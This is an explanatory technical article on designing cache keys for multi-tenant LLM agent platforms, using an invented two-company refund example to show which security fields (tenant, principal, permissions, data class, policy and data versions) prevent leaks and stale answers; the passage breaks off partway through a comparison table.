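# Cache keys in LLM agent systems: the security context they must include

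## What do LLM agents cache, and where are the trust boundaries?

A cache stores results so that a system can return a copy when a matching request arrives instead of repeating the work. Systems built on large language models (LLMs) cache a great deal because every model run takes time and costs money. The system computes a cache key from each request and uses it to look up stored results, so the contents of the key determine which requests count as the same. In a system that serves many customers, and employees with different permissions, the choice of what goes into the key affects security as well as speed.

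An LLM agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools in a loop. The model reads the request and writes a structured call to a tool, such as a database lookup or a payment service. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the output to the prompt, and the model then either calls another tool or answers. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) treats one run as a series of rounds, each made up of a model step, a tool call and a response. In the last round the model calls no tool, and the response ends the run. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent usually keeps a memory and plans over several steps. One user question can therefore trigger several model calls and several requests to outside services, most of which produce output worth caching.

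### Keys, hits and misses

Wu, Ying and colleagues, in *Cache Me, Catch You*, a security study of the software that serves LLMs, reduce the making of a key to one line:

$$k = H(S(d, m), id)$$

Here $d$ is the input and $m$ is its metadata, such as an image's dimensions. $S$ turns both into a string of bytes, and $H$ derives the key $k$ from those bytes. For exact lookups, $H$ is a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value and always gives the same value for the same input. The optional $id$ labels a user or group and keeps its entries separate from those of others.

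A cache lookup is a hit if it finds a reusable entry and a miss if it doesn't. After a miss, the system does the work and may store the result for next time. The time to live (TTL) is how long the system may use a stored result before it must fetch or compute it again. The IETF's *HTTP Caching*, the internet standard for web caches, defines an entry as "fresh" while the cache can reuse it without checking with the server it came from.

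Systems often check more than the key before reusing a stored result. A system may search only one partition, a section of the store reserved for one customer, and may run further checks after finding an entry. Cache identity means everything that must match before reuse: the key, the partition and whatever the system checks on a hit.

### Two tenants and two orders numbered 1042

Acme and Birch are two invented companies that sell goods online and rent the same support-agent platform. Each is a tenant, a customer organisation that shares a system with others but must be kept separate from them. The purpose of sharing is to save money. Arceo and Narsing point out that if a platform builds a separate copy of everything for each tenant, its costs grow in proportion to the number of tenants, even if they use it little.

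Both companies have an order numbered 1042, but the orders are unrelated. Acme's order qualifies for a $73 refund.

Acme also limits the size of refunds the agent may issue, and it revises that limit. Version 12 of the policy allows refunds up to $80, and version 13 cuts the limit to $40. A policy version identifies the exact rules in force when the system produced a result or a decision. A $73 refund is within the limit under version 12 but $33 over it under version 13.

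Two people at Acme use the agent, a manager named Mara and a clerk named Cole. Some of Acme's orders include notes from its fraud team. Acme labels these notes "restricted", and Mara may read them but Cole may not. "Restricted" is a data class, a label for how sensitive data is. Other common classes are "public" and "internal".

When Cole sends a request, Cole is its principal, the authenticated party that the request runs for. A principal can also be a service, or an agent acting for a user. The request's authorisation context includes the principal, any delegation to an agent, and the permissions in force at that moment. For Cole's request, it would record that the agent is acting on Cole's behalf and that Cole's permissions do not cover the fraud notes. An access token, a credential that the software presents with each call, often carries much of this context.

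Cole types "Can we refund order 1042?" Mara can type the same sentence, letter for letter, and so can a clerk at Birch.

### Before the model runs

Before it first calls the model, the platform can check an exact-match answer cache, which stores each complete answer under a key made from the exact text of the earlier request. A hit returns the stored answer and skips the whole run, including any tool calls. Everyone whose lookups reach the same store shares its answers. On this platform, that could be all the staff of both companies.

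A semantic cache also holds complete answers, but looks them up by similarity of meaning. The software converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and returns a stored answer if its question lies close enough to the new one. "Is 1042 refundable?" could then return the answer stored for Cole's wording. *SemanticALLI* (2026) explains that the main attraction is catching paraphrases, which users often write and exact matching misses. Setting the threshold for "close enough" is difficult, but the technique is widespread. Wu and colleagues list the popular software packages GPTCache and LangChain among those that support it, and Google, Microsoft Azure and AWS among the companies that offer or recommend it. The same parties could share a semantic cache as an exact-match cache, but there are more ways for one person's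 question to retrieve an answer stored for someone else.

If Cole's question misses in both, the agent needs to know which tools it can call. Many agents get this list from tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and the software on the agent's side may keep the list to save a round trip on later requests. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), the server attaches a TTL and a scope to each list. A "public" list may go to any user, while a "private" one may be reused only within the same authorisation context, and a different access token requires a different cache. The scope matters when lists vary by person. If Acme gives managers a tool for opening fraud notes, Mara's list contains an entry that Cole's lacks. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, a server built with the official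 Python toolkit makes every list private and immediately stale unless the developer chooses otherwise.

### Inside the loop

The platform now assembles a prompt, with tool definitions and standing instructions first, then the conversation so far, then Cole's question, and sends it to a model provider. The model computes an intermediate state for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. A prefix cache stores that state for the opening part of the prompt and reuses it when another prompt starts identically. Engineers call this key-value or KV state, where "key" is a term from the model's internal arithmetic, unrelated to cache keys.

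Prefix caching suits agents because each step of the loop resends the previous prompt with a little more at the end. The cache can reuse only the part of a prompt that exactly matches an earlier one from the first token onward. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source assistant, PrivateGPT, whose developer had put the current time, down to fractions of a second, at the top of the prompt. No two prompts began alike, so the cache never hit. The assistant still answered correctly, and the mistake showed only in the bill.

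Prompt caching makes repeated input much cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation, reading from the cache costs between 2.5% and 10% of the ordinary input price, depending on the model, and writing to it with the default five-minute lifetime costs 25% more than ordinary input. OpenAI gives the example of a prefix shared by ten requests. With one write and nine reads, the customer pays 2.15 times the price of processing the prefix once, compared with ten times without the cache. On long agent tasks, *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured reductions of 41 to 80% in total API cost, and the first token arrived 13 to 31% sooner.

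When a request hits a prefix cache, the model still writes a new answer, whereas the two answer caches return an old one. *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026) also distinguishes reusing a model's state from reusing a complete response, and notes that reusing a response means deciding whether an answer made for one request is still valid for another. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their customers' prefix caches separate, but their customer here is the platform. Acme and Birch are both inside that platform, so the provider's separation between organisations does not separate them from each other.

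The model's first output is a tool call, such as `get_order(1042)`, and a tool-result cache stores what such calls return. According to *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a web search typically takes 700 to 2,000 milliseconds and costs about $5 per thousand calls, while a weather query takes about 200 milliseconds and costs $1.60 per thousand. A cache hit saves that time and money, and agents repeat calls often enough for the savings to matter. MCP provides caching hints for lists and for reads of stored resources but not for tool-call results, so a platform that caches those results has to design its own rules.

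Zhai and colleagues first separate calls that fetch information from calls that change something. A lookup of order 1042 can be answered from a stored copy. Their system never caches a call that issues a refund, because a repeat call would then return "refund issued" without making a second payment. For calls that fetch information, they suggest TTLs of 60 seconds for real-time data, 300 seconds for computed results and an hour for static knowledge. Any run that makes the same call can share the entry. Their system records which users have requested each result, but only to predict which results are worth keeping, not to decide who may see them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general textbook, summarizes the usual practice as caching tool results for identical inputs within a time window.

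The order details go back into the prompt and the model runs again, with most of that prompt already in the prefix cache. Some systems also cache the plan at this level. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) describes *plan caching* as extracting a template from a finished run and having a small model adapt it to the next task.

### Before the refund goes out

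Next, the model proposes a $73 refund. Before any money moves, the call should pass through an enforcement point, the component that allows or blocks an action at the moment it would take effect. Fixed rules, another model or a person may make the decision, and a decision cache stores earlier decisions for reuse.

Caches of permission decisions vary a lot in how widely they share entries. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that guards coding agents' access to files, programs and the network, uses a model to allow or deny each access. It reuses a decision only within the same run, assuming it stays valid while the task stays fixed. Each cache hit saves one model call. The "always allow" button in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classes with permissions that last a whole session, saves the user repeated prompts.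 *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) goes further and saves reviewers time by reusing a human reviewer's approval in later workflows, but only if the policy version is the same, the circumstances match and the reviewer's credentials still suffice. On a cache miss, the decision goes back to a person.

The model then writes its answer to Cole. The platform may store that answer in the exact-match or semantic cache, and the next person who asks about order 1042 could receive it.

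### The four boundaries

A trust boundary is a line between parties or states whose data and authority must not mix without a check. The example contains four.

The tenant boundary separates Acme from Birch. It is the most familiar of the four boundaries, and is usually what "isolation" refers to in descriptions of shared platforms. The principal boundary separates Mara from Cole, who both work for Acme and can open the same order.

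The data-class boundary separates the ordinary details of an order from the restricted fraud notes, and can divide a single record. It differs from the principal boundary, though the two are easy to confuse because the manager in the example, Mara, is also the person who may read the notes. If Acme hired a second manager with Mara's permissions, the two managers would be different principals with access to the same data classes, and one manager's approval would not count as the other's. Mara can also cross the data-class boundary without any change of principal, by asking for a delivery date and then for the fraud notes.

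The boundary between policy versions 12 and 13 separates requests by time. Cole can ask about order 1042 just before Acme switches to version 13 and again just after, with the same tenant, principal, order and wording. Giving each user a private cache, which the IETF standard defines as one dedicated to a single user, would therefore not enforce this boundary, although it would keep Mara's stored results away from Cole and both of theirs away from Birch.

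## Why is a hash of the prompt not a safe cache key?

When Cole, Mara and a clerk at Birch each type "Can we refund order 1042?", a hash function gives all three sentences the same key. The right answers can differ, because they depend on facts that the sentence leaves out. In symbols, a result $r$ is

$$r = f(p, c)$$

where $p$ is the prompt and $c$ is everything else that affects the result. For an agent, $c$ includes who is asking, what that person may do, which documents the system retrieves, which policy applies and what state the tools are in. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in large companies, has a longer list of things that should restrict retrieval, including geography, contracts, permissions that expire and the business purpose of the request.

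A cache keyed on the prompt alone computes $k = H(p)$. If one request runs in context $c_1$ and a later request with the same prompt runs in context $c_2$, both have the key $k$, so the cache returns the answer $f(p, c_1)$ to someone who needed $f(p, c_2)$. This is safe only if the two answers are equal for every pair of contexts that can reach the same store. Some questions meet that condition, such as "What does 'chargeback' mean?", which has the same answer at Acme and at Birch. For the rest, the cache identity has to include the parts of $c$ that affect the answer.

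Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on threat monitoring, give the example of two users who both ask "What is my recent project status?" If the cache key comes only from the text, the second user can receive the first user's status. A stronger hash function wouldn't help, because it only makes different inputs less likely to produce the same hash, and here the inputs are the same.

### Two conditions for reuse

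Reuse is safe only if it meets two separate conditions. The same-result condition is that equal keys imply equal correct results:

$$k_1 = k_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(p_1, c_1) = f(p_2, c_2)$$

Models word their answers differently from run to run, so two text answers must count as equal if they are equally right, even when the wording differs. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of attacks on semantic caches, uses the term "cache-hit validity" for much the same requirement, that the stored answer must be correct and complete for the new question.

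The entitlement condition is that the new requester, $u_2$, may see the stored result, $r_1$. If $P$ is the access policy, then

$$P(u_2, r_1) = \text{permit}$$

The same-result condition can hold while the entitlement condition fails. Suppose one of Acme's tools opens the payroll file, which Mara may read and Cole may not. Arceo and Narsing point out that agents call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's, so this tool returns the same file whoever is asking. The platform therefore checks the user's permissions before it calls the tool. If it looks in the cache before making that check, Cole gets a copy of the file. A test that compared the cached output with a fresh one would miss the problem, because the two are identical.

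A cached result can also meet the entitlement condition but be wrong. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that prints the file `foo.py`, patches it and prints it again. A cache keyed on the tool's name and arguments answers the second print with the text from before the patch, which the agent is allowed to read but which is out of date.

The entitlement condition is redundant if $f$ includes the access check, because the correct result for someone without access is then a refusal. In the payroll case, the check is outside $f$, the function whose output the cache stores, so comparing outputs can't reveal that a user lacks access.

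*Safety as Computation* (Spera, 2026) gives a harder case. Two tenants would both get the answer "Balance: $247.50", but the system generated the first tenant's copy using a permission to read personal data, which the second tenant lacks. Spera's rule forbids giving that copy to the second tenant, even though the text is identical. It's debatable whether this hit would harm anyone, because the second tenant could have obtained the same words legitimately. But checking that would require generating the second answer, which is the work the cache was supposed to save. Spera also reports that 14.3% of a semantic cache's hits were unsafe, and presents this as a risk for platforms with many tenants. But the test data had no tenants, and the errors were mix-ups between subjects such as hotels and restaurants.

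A cache can test the same-result condition thoroughly without checking who is asking. *FinCacheServe* (Zeng and Jin, 2026) describes an answer cache for questions about company filings. The cache reuses an answer only if the company, period and type of question match, every source document has the same version, and the evidence, tool outputs, model and model settings are unchanged. None of these checks identifies the user, so two employees with different permissions would both pass them, unless their permissions changed which documents the search returned.

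### Four wrong hits

If the support platform keeps one exact-match answer cache for all its customers and keys it by a hash of the question, a different kind of wrong hit can occur at each of the four trust boundaries.

Cole asks "Can we refund order 1042?" and the cache stores "Yes, order 1042 qualifies for a $73 refund." A clerk at Birch types the same sentence about Birch's order 1042 and gets Acme's answer. Birch has learned about an Acme customer's order, and its clerk may promise a $73 refund on an order that doesn't qualify. This cache hit crosses the tenant boundary and fails both conditions.

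A cache hit can return one principal's answer to another, even within Acme. Mara asks "What did I decide about order 1042?" and the cache stores "You approved the refund." Cole then asks the same question and gets Mara's answer. This reveals no secret if Acme lets all its staff see refund decisions, but the answer is false for Cole, who approved nothing. If Acme requires two people to approve a refund, the conversation logs now seem to show two approvals.

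A key made only from the prompt's hash can let restricted data cross the data-class boundary. Suppose Mara asks "Is there anything unusual about order 1042?" and the cached answer quotes the restricted fraud notes. When Cole asks the same question, the cache returns that answer, and Cole reads the notes. Adding the user's name to the key would prevent this leak, but not one where Mara asks the question on an internal screen and then again in a chat window whose replies go to the customer.

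The last cache hit involves only one user. Under version 12 of the policy, Cole asks "Can we refund order 1042?" and the cache stores "Yes, $73 is within the $80 limit." Acme then switches to version 13, which lowers the limit below $73. When Cole asks again, the cache returns the old answer because the prompt hash is the same. Cole is allowed to read that answer, but it is now wrong, and the customer hears that a refund over the new limit is on its way.

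### What a hit skips

On a cache miss, other parts of the system would catch some of these errors. Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a store of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. Arceo and Narsing define the documents that a search may safely return as

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \,\land\, P(u, d) = \text{permit}\}$$

User $u$ with query $q$ gets only the documents in the collection $D$ that score above a relevance threshold $\theta$ and that the policy permits $u$ to see.

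Searching by relevance alone gives almost no protection. Arceo and Narsing tested a store of 300 documents belonging to three invented tenants, using queries from one tenant that targeted another's documents. Without a permission filter, 98 to 100% of these queries returned something they shouldn't have. With the filter, none did. The filter also stopped all 90 attempts to get around the rules by putting malicious instructions in the prompt, and it added about 19 milliseconds to each search.

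When a system checks its answer cache before searching, as the support platform does, a hit returns the stored answer without a search. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which a hit in the answer cache doesn't use the search service, the web or the model. The permission filter therefore never runs for the second requester, who receives an answer based on the first requester's permissions.

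*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, concludes that late access checks are far riskier than early ones, and that checks inside the database eliminate leaks between tenants during retrieval. An answer cache in front of the database bypasses even those checks. If the cache gave one tenant's answer to another, a measurement of retrieval leaks would still show zero, because a cache hit retrieves nothing from the database.

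Caching search results instead of answers doesn't solve the problem. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026) describes a system that reuses stored search results from the same or a similar query, and searches the documents only if it finds none. Shah excludes these hits from the count of wrong cached answers because the model still writes a new answer each time. But if two users with different permissions share the store, the new answer can draw on documents that only the first user may see.

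A tool-result cache bypasses the tool's own access check in the same way. The system that Zhai and colleagues built intercepts each tool call and forwards it to the tool only on a miss. On a hit, a payment service that normally checks every caller can't do so, because the call never reaches it.

### Why the hit rate looks healthy

A cache dashboard typically shows the hit rate, the response time and the money saved, and a wrong hit improves all three. It also raises no error, because the user still gets a fluent answer.

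In Zeng and Jin's tests, the hit rate was a poor guide to whether a cache served outdated results. Their full system answered 53.31% of 544 requests from the cache and served no outdated results. With the check for changed documents switched off, the hit rate was the same, but 126 of the 544 outputs were outdated. An engineer choosing by hit rate would have picked a looser design that matched only the meaning of the request and did not check for changes. It answered 76.47% of requests from the cache but also served 126 outdated outputs.

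Shah proposes measuring the "unsafe-served rate", the share of all queries that receive a wrong cached answer. In one test on multi-turn conversations, Shah changed numbers in the source documents after the cache had stored answers based on them. An ordinary semantic cache answered 56.5% of queries, and 51.5% of all queries got a wrong cached answer. Caching did not cause all of these errors, because the measure also counts answers that were wrong when the model first wrote them. On another dataset, 15.5% of queries got a wrong cached answer even when the test only repeated earlier questions. Adding Shah's checks cut the rate in the first test from 51.5% to 1.5%, mostly by preventing reuse. With the checks, the cache answered only 4 of 200 queries, and 3 of those answers were wrong.

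Zhang and colleagues recommend an alert for sudden falls in the hit rate, say from 40% to 2%, because an attacker may be forcing the system to repeat computationally intensive work. Accidentally dropping the tenant from the key raises the hit rate, so this alert won't fire. They also suggest logging any hit where the requester's tenant or session differs from the one recorded with the entry. That would catch the Birch clerk's hit only if the platform records the tenant with each entry, and a platform that does so could also refuse the hit.

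### How often keys without context go wrong

Building a tool call's cache key from its arguments alone is equivalent to hashing only the prompt. Yun, Min and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a key returns the wrong output in *TwinHash*. They ran five general agent frameworks on three benchmarks, which covered mathematics, programming and questions that need several documents, with 10 or 15 tasks for each pairing of framework and benchmark. The tools included web and document search, calculators and code execution.

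They also studied two agents built for particular jobs. One handles customer service for a simulated airline and a simulated shop, and reads and writes a database. For this agent, they replayed recorded runs by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, which contained 2,809 database reads for the airline and 8,042 for the shop. The other is a command-line coding agent, which they ran on 15 software-repair tasks.

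Across these workloads, 31 to 95% of tool outputs were exact copies of earlier ones, so a cache could reuse many of them. For database lookups, the argument-only cache always returned the same bytes as a fresh call. For document retrieval, web search and calls that asked a model to write code or text, it returned different bytes from a fresh call in 18 to 100% of repeated calls, depending on the type. The top of that range probably overstates the harm, since two differently worded answers from a model can both be right.

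TwinHash itself adds several rules about when a stored result is reusable. Yun and colleagues removed the rules one at a time to see what each prevented:

| Rule removed | What the rule does | Wrong hits without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output check | Excludes tools that give different outputs for the same key | 251 of 10,330 (2.4%) |
| Task scope | Keeps command-line results from one code repository out of work on another | 126 of 126 (100%) |
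| State epochs | Changes the key when the data that the call reads has changed | 22 of 103 (21%) |

With all the rules in place, there were no wrong hits. The task-scope result is the closest to the problem of Acme and Birch. The same command to print a file refers to a different file in each repository, just as `get_order(1042)` refers to a different order at each company, and every shared result was wrong. The 2.4% for the output check is an average over tools with very different error rates, so it may look tolerable even though some tools have higher rates.

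The perfect score for database lookups also depends on the data staying still. Yun and colleagues ran three more replays in which the data changed during the work:

- In the customer-service replay, 100 airline sessions shared one database and 230 shop sessions shared another. Between 21 and 24% of the tool calls wrote to the database.
- In a replay of 4,495 database tasks, groups of eight sessions shared a database, and an outside program had a 50% chance of changing a row after each statement.
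- In the coding replay, 114 edits per run changed files without the agent's involvement.

A cache that tracked only directly visible changes, such as a session's own writes, served outdated results on up to 66% of database hits and 93% of file hits. When a cache kept an epoch for each record, table or file and was notified of each change before the next read that depended on it, the cache served no outdated results and could still answer 7 to 79% of reads. Web pages don't provide such notifications, and the results of 28.6% of the web searches changed over 65 days, although 97% of searches repeated within a single task returned the same results.

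TwinHash measures wrong outputs, not leaks between customers. None of its tests involves two users with different permissions, and its keys have no field for the principal. In the customer-service replays, 34.7% of the tool output, by volume, came from results first cached during a different task. Yun and colleagues count this reuse as a saving, which is correct under the same-result condition. In a real shop, different tasks would often belong to different people, and those hits would also have to meet the entitlement condition.

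### When the prompt already contains the context

Most of $c$ is in $p$ by the time the model writes its final answer, because the prompt then contains the standing instructions, the conversation, the retrieved documents and the tool outputs. A hash of the whole prompt, together with the model's name and settings, is therefore a largely defensible key for a cache at that point. Cole's prompt contains Acme's order and the Birch clerk's contains Birch's, so the hashes differ. The entitlement condition may hold as well. If the system has just retrieved every document under the new requester's own permissions, and the prompt exactly matches an earlier one, the stored answer probably rests on material that the requester is allowed to see.

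The answer caches described earlier instead act on the user's question before the system has retrieved anything, because avoiding retrieval is part of the saving. Their $p$ is therefore only the question, which is one sentence long.

A tool-result cache is used later, after the model writes a tool call, but its key can be built from even less information than a hash of the prompt. If the platform uses the same instructions for every customer, the model will correctly write `get_order(1042)` for both Acme and Birch. Even if the prompt names the company, the call's arguments don't, so a key built from them omits the name.

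Some of the security context never enters the prompt. Permissions are usually in the access token, which is not passed to the model. The refund limit may be set at the enforcement point, while the prompt only tells the model to follow the current refund policy. That instruction is the same under versions 12 and 13 of the policy, so hashing it can't distinguish them.

Even when the prompt describes the user, the user may have typed that description. If Mara's prompt differs from Cole's only by the words "I'm a manager", Cole can type them too and get Mara's key. Developers also have a reason to keep user details out of prompts, since text that varies between users reduces prefix-cache hits when it comes near the start. An engineer who removes the user's name and role to save money may be removing the only text that made two users' keys different.

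## Which fields must a safe cache identity contain?

Because some of the security context never reaches the prompt, the platform has to add it to the cache identity deliberately. Hariri and Chaudhary (2026), in *ProofPaths*, describe a system that does this. Its agents grade students' work and interview students about it, and its cache key is

$$K_z = H(\text{encode}(\sigma, z, v_z, d_z, c_z))$$

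Here $H$ is a cryptographic hash, and "encode" joins the fields into one unambiguous string. The access scope $\sigma$ identifies the institution, course and user. The stage $z$ is a step such as transcribing a page, and $v_z$ is the version of that step's output format. The remaining fields, $d_z$ and $c_z$, are hashes of the inputs and the step's settings. For transcription, the settings include the model's revision and instructions. If a student replaces a solution or a teacher edits the grading instructions, the key changes and the system grades the work again. The system also checks the requester's authorisation before it looks in the cache, which would have kept the payroll file from Cole in the earlier example.

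A business platform needs more fields, because its policies change and its records mix data classes:

| Field | Wrong reuse it prevents | Where the value comes from | When it may be left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant | Birch gets Acme's answer about order 1042 | The authenticated login or API credential | No tenant's data or settings affect the result, and it is public |
| Principal, with any agent and delegation | Cole gets Mara's "You approved the refund" | The access token | The result is the same for everyone with these permissions |
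| Effective permissions | Cole gets a payroll file that only Mara may open | The permission system, at the time of the request | Everyone who can reach the entry may read everything behind it |
| Data class | A reply to a customer quotes the fraud notes | Labels on the data read, and the platform's record of who will see the reply | All the data has one class, and every destination may receive it |
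| Policy version | Cole hears that $73 is within a limit that is now $40 | The policy service | No policy affects the result |
| Model, system-prompt and tool versions | A user gets an answer from a tool version with a known bug | The deployment's configuration | That component had no part in the result |
| Normalised arguments | A call for order 1042 returns order 1043 | The tool call, after validation | Only for arguments that can't affect the result, such as a logging ID |
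| Version of the data read | An agent sees a file as it was before a patch | The database or file store | The data never changes |
| Task or session scope | A file from one code repository turns up in work on another | The software that runs the agent | The call names everything it depends on |
| Key-format version | A request matches an entry written under older rules | A constant in the platform's code | Never |

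### Where the values come from

Anyone who can set an identity field can choose whose stored results to search. The tenant, principal and permissions must therefore come from the authenticated request, never from the prompt or the model's output. If a model writes `get_order(1042, tenant="birch")` during Mara's session, the platform should ignore the tenant argument and use the tenant from her login. The order number has to come from the model's tool call, but it only describes the request and gives no authority to read anything.

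*Cooldown Landmines* (2026) describes an LLM gateway, software that forwards requests to one of several deployments of a model, that records recent failures separately for each tenant. The gateway identifies the tenant by the registered name of the caller's API key or, if there is none, by the user ID, and takes both from the authenticated request. Requests with neither go into one default tenant. Callers in that tenant share only the gateway's temporary pause in using a failed deployment. In an answer cache, the same default would make all callers with missing identities share cached answers, so a request that lacks a required field should skip the cache.

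A model can also mislabel the kind of call it is making. Zhai and colleagues' tool cache never stores calls that change something, and it applies this rule in fixed code because a model's judgement might be inconsistent. But a model still writes the description that the code acts on, including whether the call is a lookup or a command. If the model describes a refund as a lookup, the cache may store the refund's result. Developers can avoid this by declaring each tool as a lookup or a command when they register it.

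### Fields that are easy to get wrong

The principal field should identify the user, the agent and the particular delegation. Suppose Mara lets the agent read order details but not fraud notes, which Mara can still open directly in Acme's own system. If the key contained only "mara", an answer cached during one of those direct sessions could reach the agent and reveal the notes.

Effective permissions are the permissions that remain after the platform applies every limit on a request, including the user's own permissions and the terms of the delegation. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists different outputs for users with different permissions, given the same input, as a basic requirement of access control. A cache that ignores permissions can't meet that requirement, even if the model responds correctly on every cache miss.

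A cache key should include version fields only for the components that contributed to the result. `get_order(1042)` returns the same record whichever model wrote the call, so a tool-result cache can omit the model's version and keep its entries through a model upgrade. An answer cache must include the model's version because the model generated the answer.

Normalising means converting different ways of writing the same request into one form, so that "#1042" and "order 1042" match. It can greatly increase safe reuse. In tests by Zeng and Jin, a cache that matched only identical wording, and dropped answers when their source documents changed, answered 2.57% of requests. Their system reached the 53.31% mentioned earlier largely because it reduces each question to a company, a period and a type of analysis. But turning free text into fields is error-prone. Human auditors judged the extracted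 fields unsafe for reuse in 103 of the 487 requests they checked. The system sends such requests to the model.

Task scope keeps one repository's files out of work on another. It also matters because the same action can deserve different levels of trust in different tasks. *AgentBouncer* gives this as its reason for confining stored access decisions to a single task.

The key-format version prevents incorrect matches with old entries when engineers change what a value in the key means. Adding a field doesn't require a new version, because it already changes the key's hash. But suppose the platform once dropped currencies from amounts, so that both $73 and €73 became "73". A later release writes euros as "73 EUR" but leaves dollars as "73". A request about dollars could then match an old entry about euros. Changing the format version from 2 to 3 changes every key, so new requests can't match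 old entries.

### Three places for a field

A field can select the partition that the system searches, form part of the key, or be stored with the result as metadata that the system checks on a hit.

It makes sense to give each tenant its own cache partition. A search on behalf of Birch's clerk then never touches Acme's entries, even if a bug makes two keys equal. This is especially important in a semantic cache, which accepts approximate matches. Adding "tenant: acme" to a question before computing its embedding would move the embedding slightly away from that of the same question asked at Birch, but perhaps not past the similarity threshold.

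The partition has to guarantee that cache entries aren't shared across it. *CacheProbe* (2026), a study of prompt caches behind gateways, contrasts this guarantee with OpenAI's `prompt_cache_key`, which influences which server handles a request. Giving each user a different value makes sharing less likely, but the number of servers is finite, so two users can still end up on the same one.

Values that the system knows before the lookup and that must match exactly belong in the key. If the key includes the policy version, a request made under version 13 produces a different hash from one made under version 12, so it misses the older cache entry without any further code.

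Metadata suits values that the system learns only while doing the work. It also allows tests other than equality, such as whether Cole is on the list of people who may read an answer. But every route to the cache has to run the check, and a developer who adds a new route may forget it. The check can also lower the hit rate. If Mara's and Cole's requests have the same key and the cache keeps one entry per key, Cole fails the check on Mara's answer, the agent runs again, and Cole's answer overwrites Mara's.

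Checking a field after a cache hit can leak information even when the check works. On the Chromium mailing list, Matt Menke explained why the `Vary: Origin` header isn't enough to stop one site from probing what another has cached. The browser has to load part of the entry from disk to compare the requesting site with the one recorded there, and the time this takes reveals that the entry exists. Putting the field in the key or the partition avoids this, because a request with the wrong value finds no entry.

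The data version can go in the key or be stored with the cached answer. A call such as `get_order(1042)` identifies the record the tool will read, so the platform can put that record's version in the key. A question in plain English doesn't identify which records the agent will open, so the platform can instead store a list of the records and versions behind each answer, and check on a hit that all of them are still current. Zeng and Jin go further by running the document search before they consult the answer cache. Their system compares a fingerprint of the documents it has just found with the one stored beside the answer. If the fingerprints match, the system avoids the model call, but it still has to run the search.

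### Checking a result's sensitivity label

When Mara asks "Is there anything unusual about order 1042?", the platform can check what she may read but can't predict what the answer will draw on. The agent may open the fraud notes, or it may find a late delivery and stop. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a "current label" to summarise the labels of all the data a program has observed so far. The final label exists only when the run ends, so it can't be part of a key the platform computes at the start. The platform has to store it beside the answer and check it on a cache hit.

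Information-flow control, a branch of computer security that tracks labels as data moves through a program, provides a rule for working out the label. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents. In the simplest version, data is either public or secret, and anything derived from both is secret. In a more detailed version, the label is the set of people who may read the data. A result derived from $n$ inputs with reader sets $R_1, \ldots, R_n$ then has the label

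$$R = R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \cdots \cap R_n$$

Suppose Mara, Cole and a second manager, Priya, may read the ordinary details of order 1042, while Mara, Priya and a fraud analyst may read the notes. Only Mara and Priya may read an answer based on both. The cache can return it to Priya, but Cole's request must miss.

Software can't reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's output, so Costa and colleagues give each response the combined label of the whole conversation and the tool definitions. If the fraud notes are in the conversation, even an answer that mentions only a delivery date is restricted.

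Restricted data can also affect a result without appearing in it. An agent's plan might include the rule "If the order has fraud notes, reply that the refund is under review." The fixed reply quotes nothing from the notes, but anyone who knows the rule can infer that the notes exist. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data from one query to the next, covers this case by adding the condition's label to every step that depends on the condition. Its rules never allow processing to make data less confidential.

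On a hit, the platform should check everyone who will see the reply, and not only the person who asked. If $A$ is that audience, the cache may return the result only if

$$A \subseteq R$$

Costa and colleagues apply this rule to tools that send information out, such as email, and *SPA* makes a similar check before it displays anything. When Mara asks the question in a chat window that a customer can see, $A$ includes the customer, who isn't among the readers of the fraud notes, so the request misses the cache even though Mara has asked the same question before with the same permissions.

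A platform could instead include in the key the highest data class the audience may see, which it knows before the lookup. This is safe only if every tool respects that limit. It also creates duplicates. For example, the same answer about a delivery date would need one entry for internal screens and another for the customer chat.

Labels can record trust as well as secrecy. In *APPA* (2026), a label has a set of authorised readers and a level of trust, such as "suspicious" or "trusted". A tool-result cache needs to store both parts. If it stored only the text of a suspicious web page, a later hit could bring that text into a new conversation without the "suspicious" label.

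The strictest-label rule has a well-known weakness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of "label explosion", in which combining sources eventually gives every piece of data every label, making the labels useless. In a cache, the reader sets would shrink until almost nobody could reuse anything. One remedy is to keep sensitive data out of the model's context until the task needs it. Costa and colleagues' system puts a tool result in a variable if showing it to the model would make the conversation's label stricter. The model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. At Acme, all support staff could still reuse an answer about delivery, as long as the agent never opened the notes.

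### One entry per user or one per permission set

Giving each user separate cache keys is the simplest way to keep one user's results from another, but it also prevents users with identical permissions from sharing entries. The alternative is to include a hash of the user's full list of effective permissions in the key, so that everyone with the same list shares entries.

Suppose Acme has 60 support staff: 50 clerks, 8 managers and 2 fraud analysts. Everyone in a group has the same permissions. If each person asks the same 20 questions once, the platform receives 1,200 requests.

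| Key | Entries | Hits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One per user | 60 × 20 = 1,200 | 0 |
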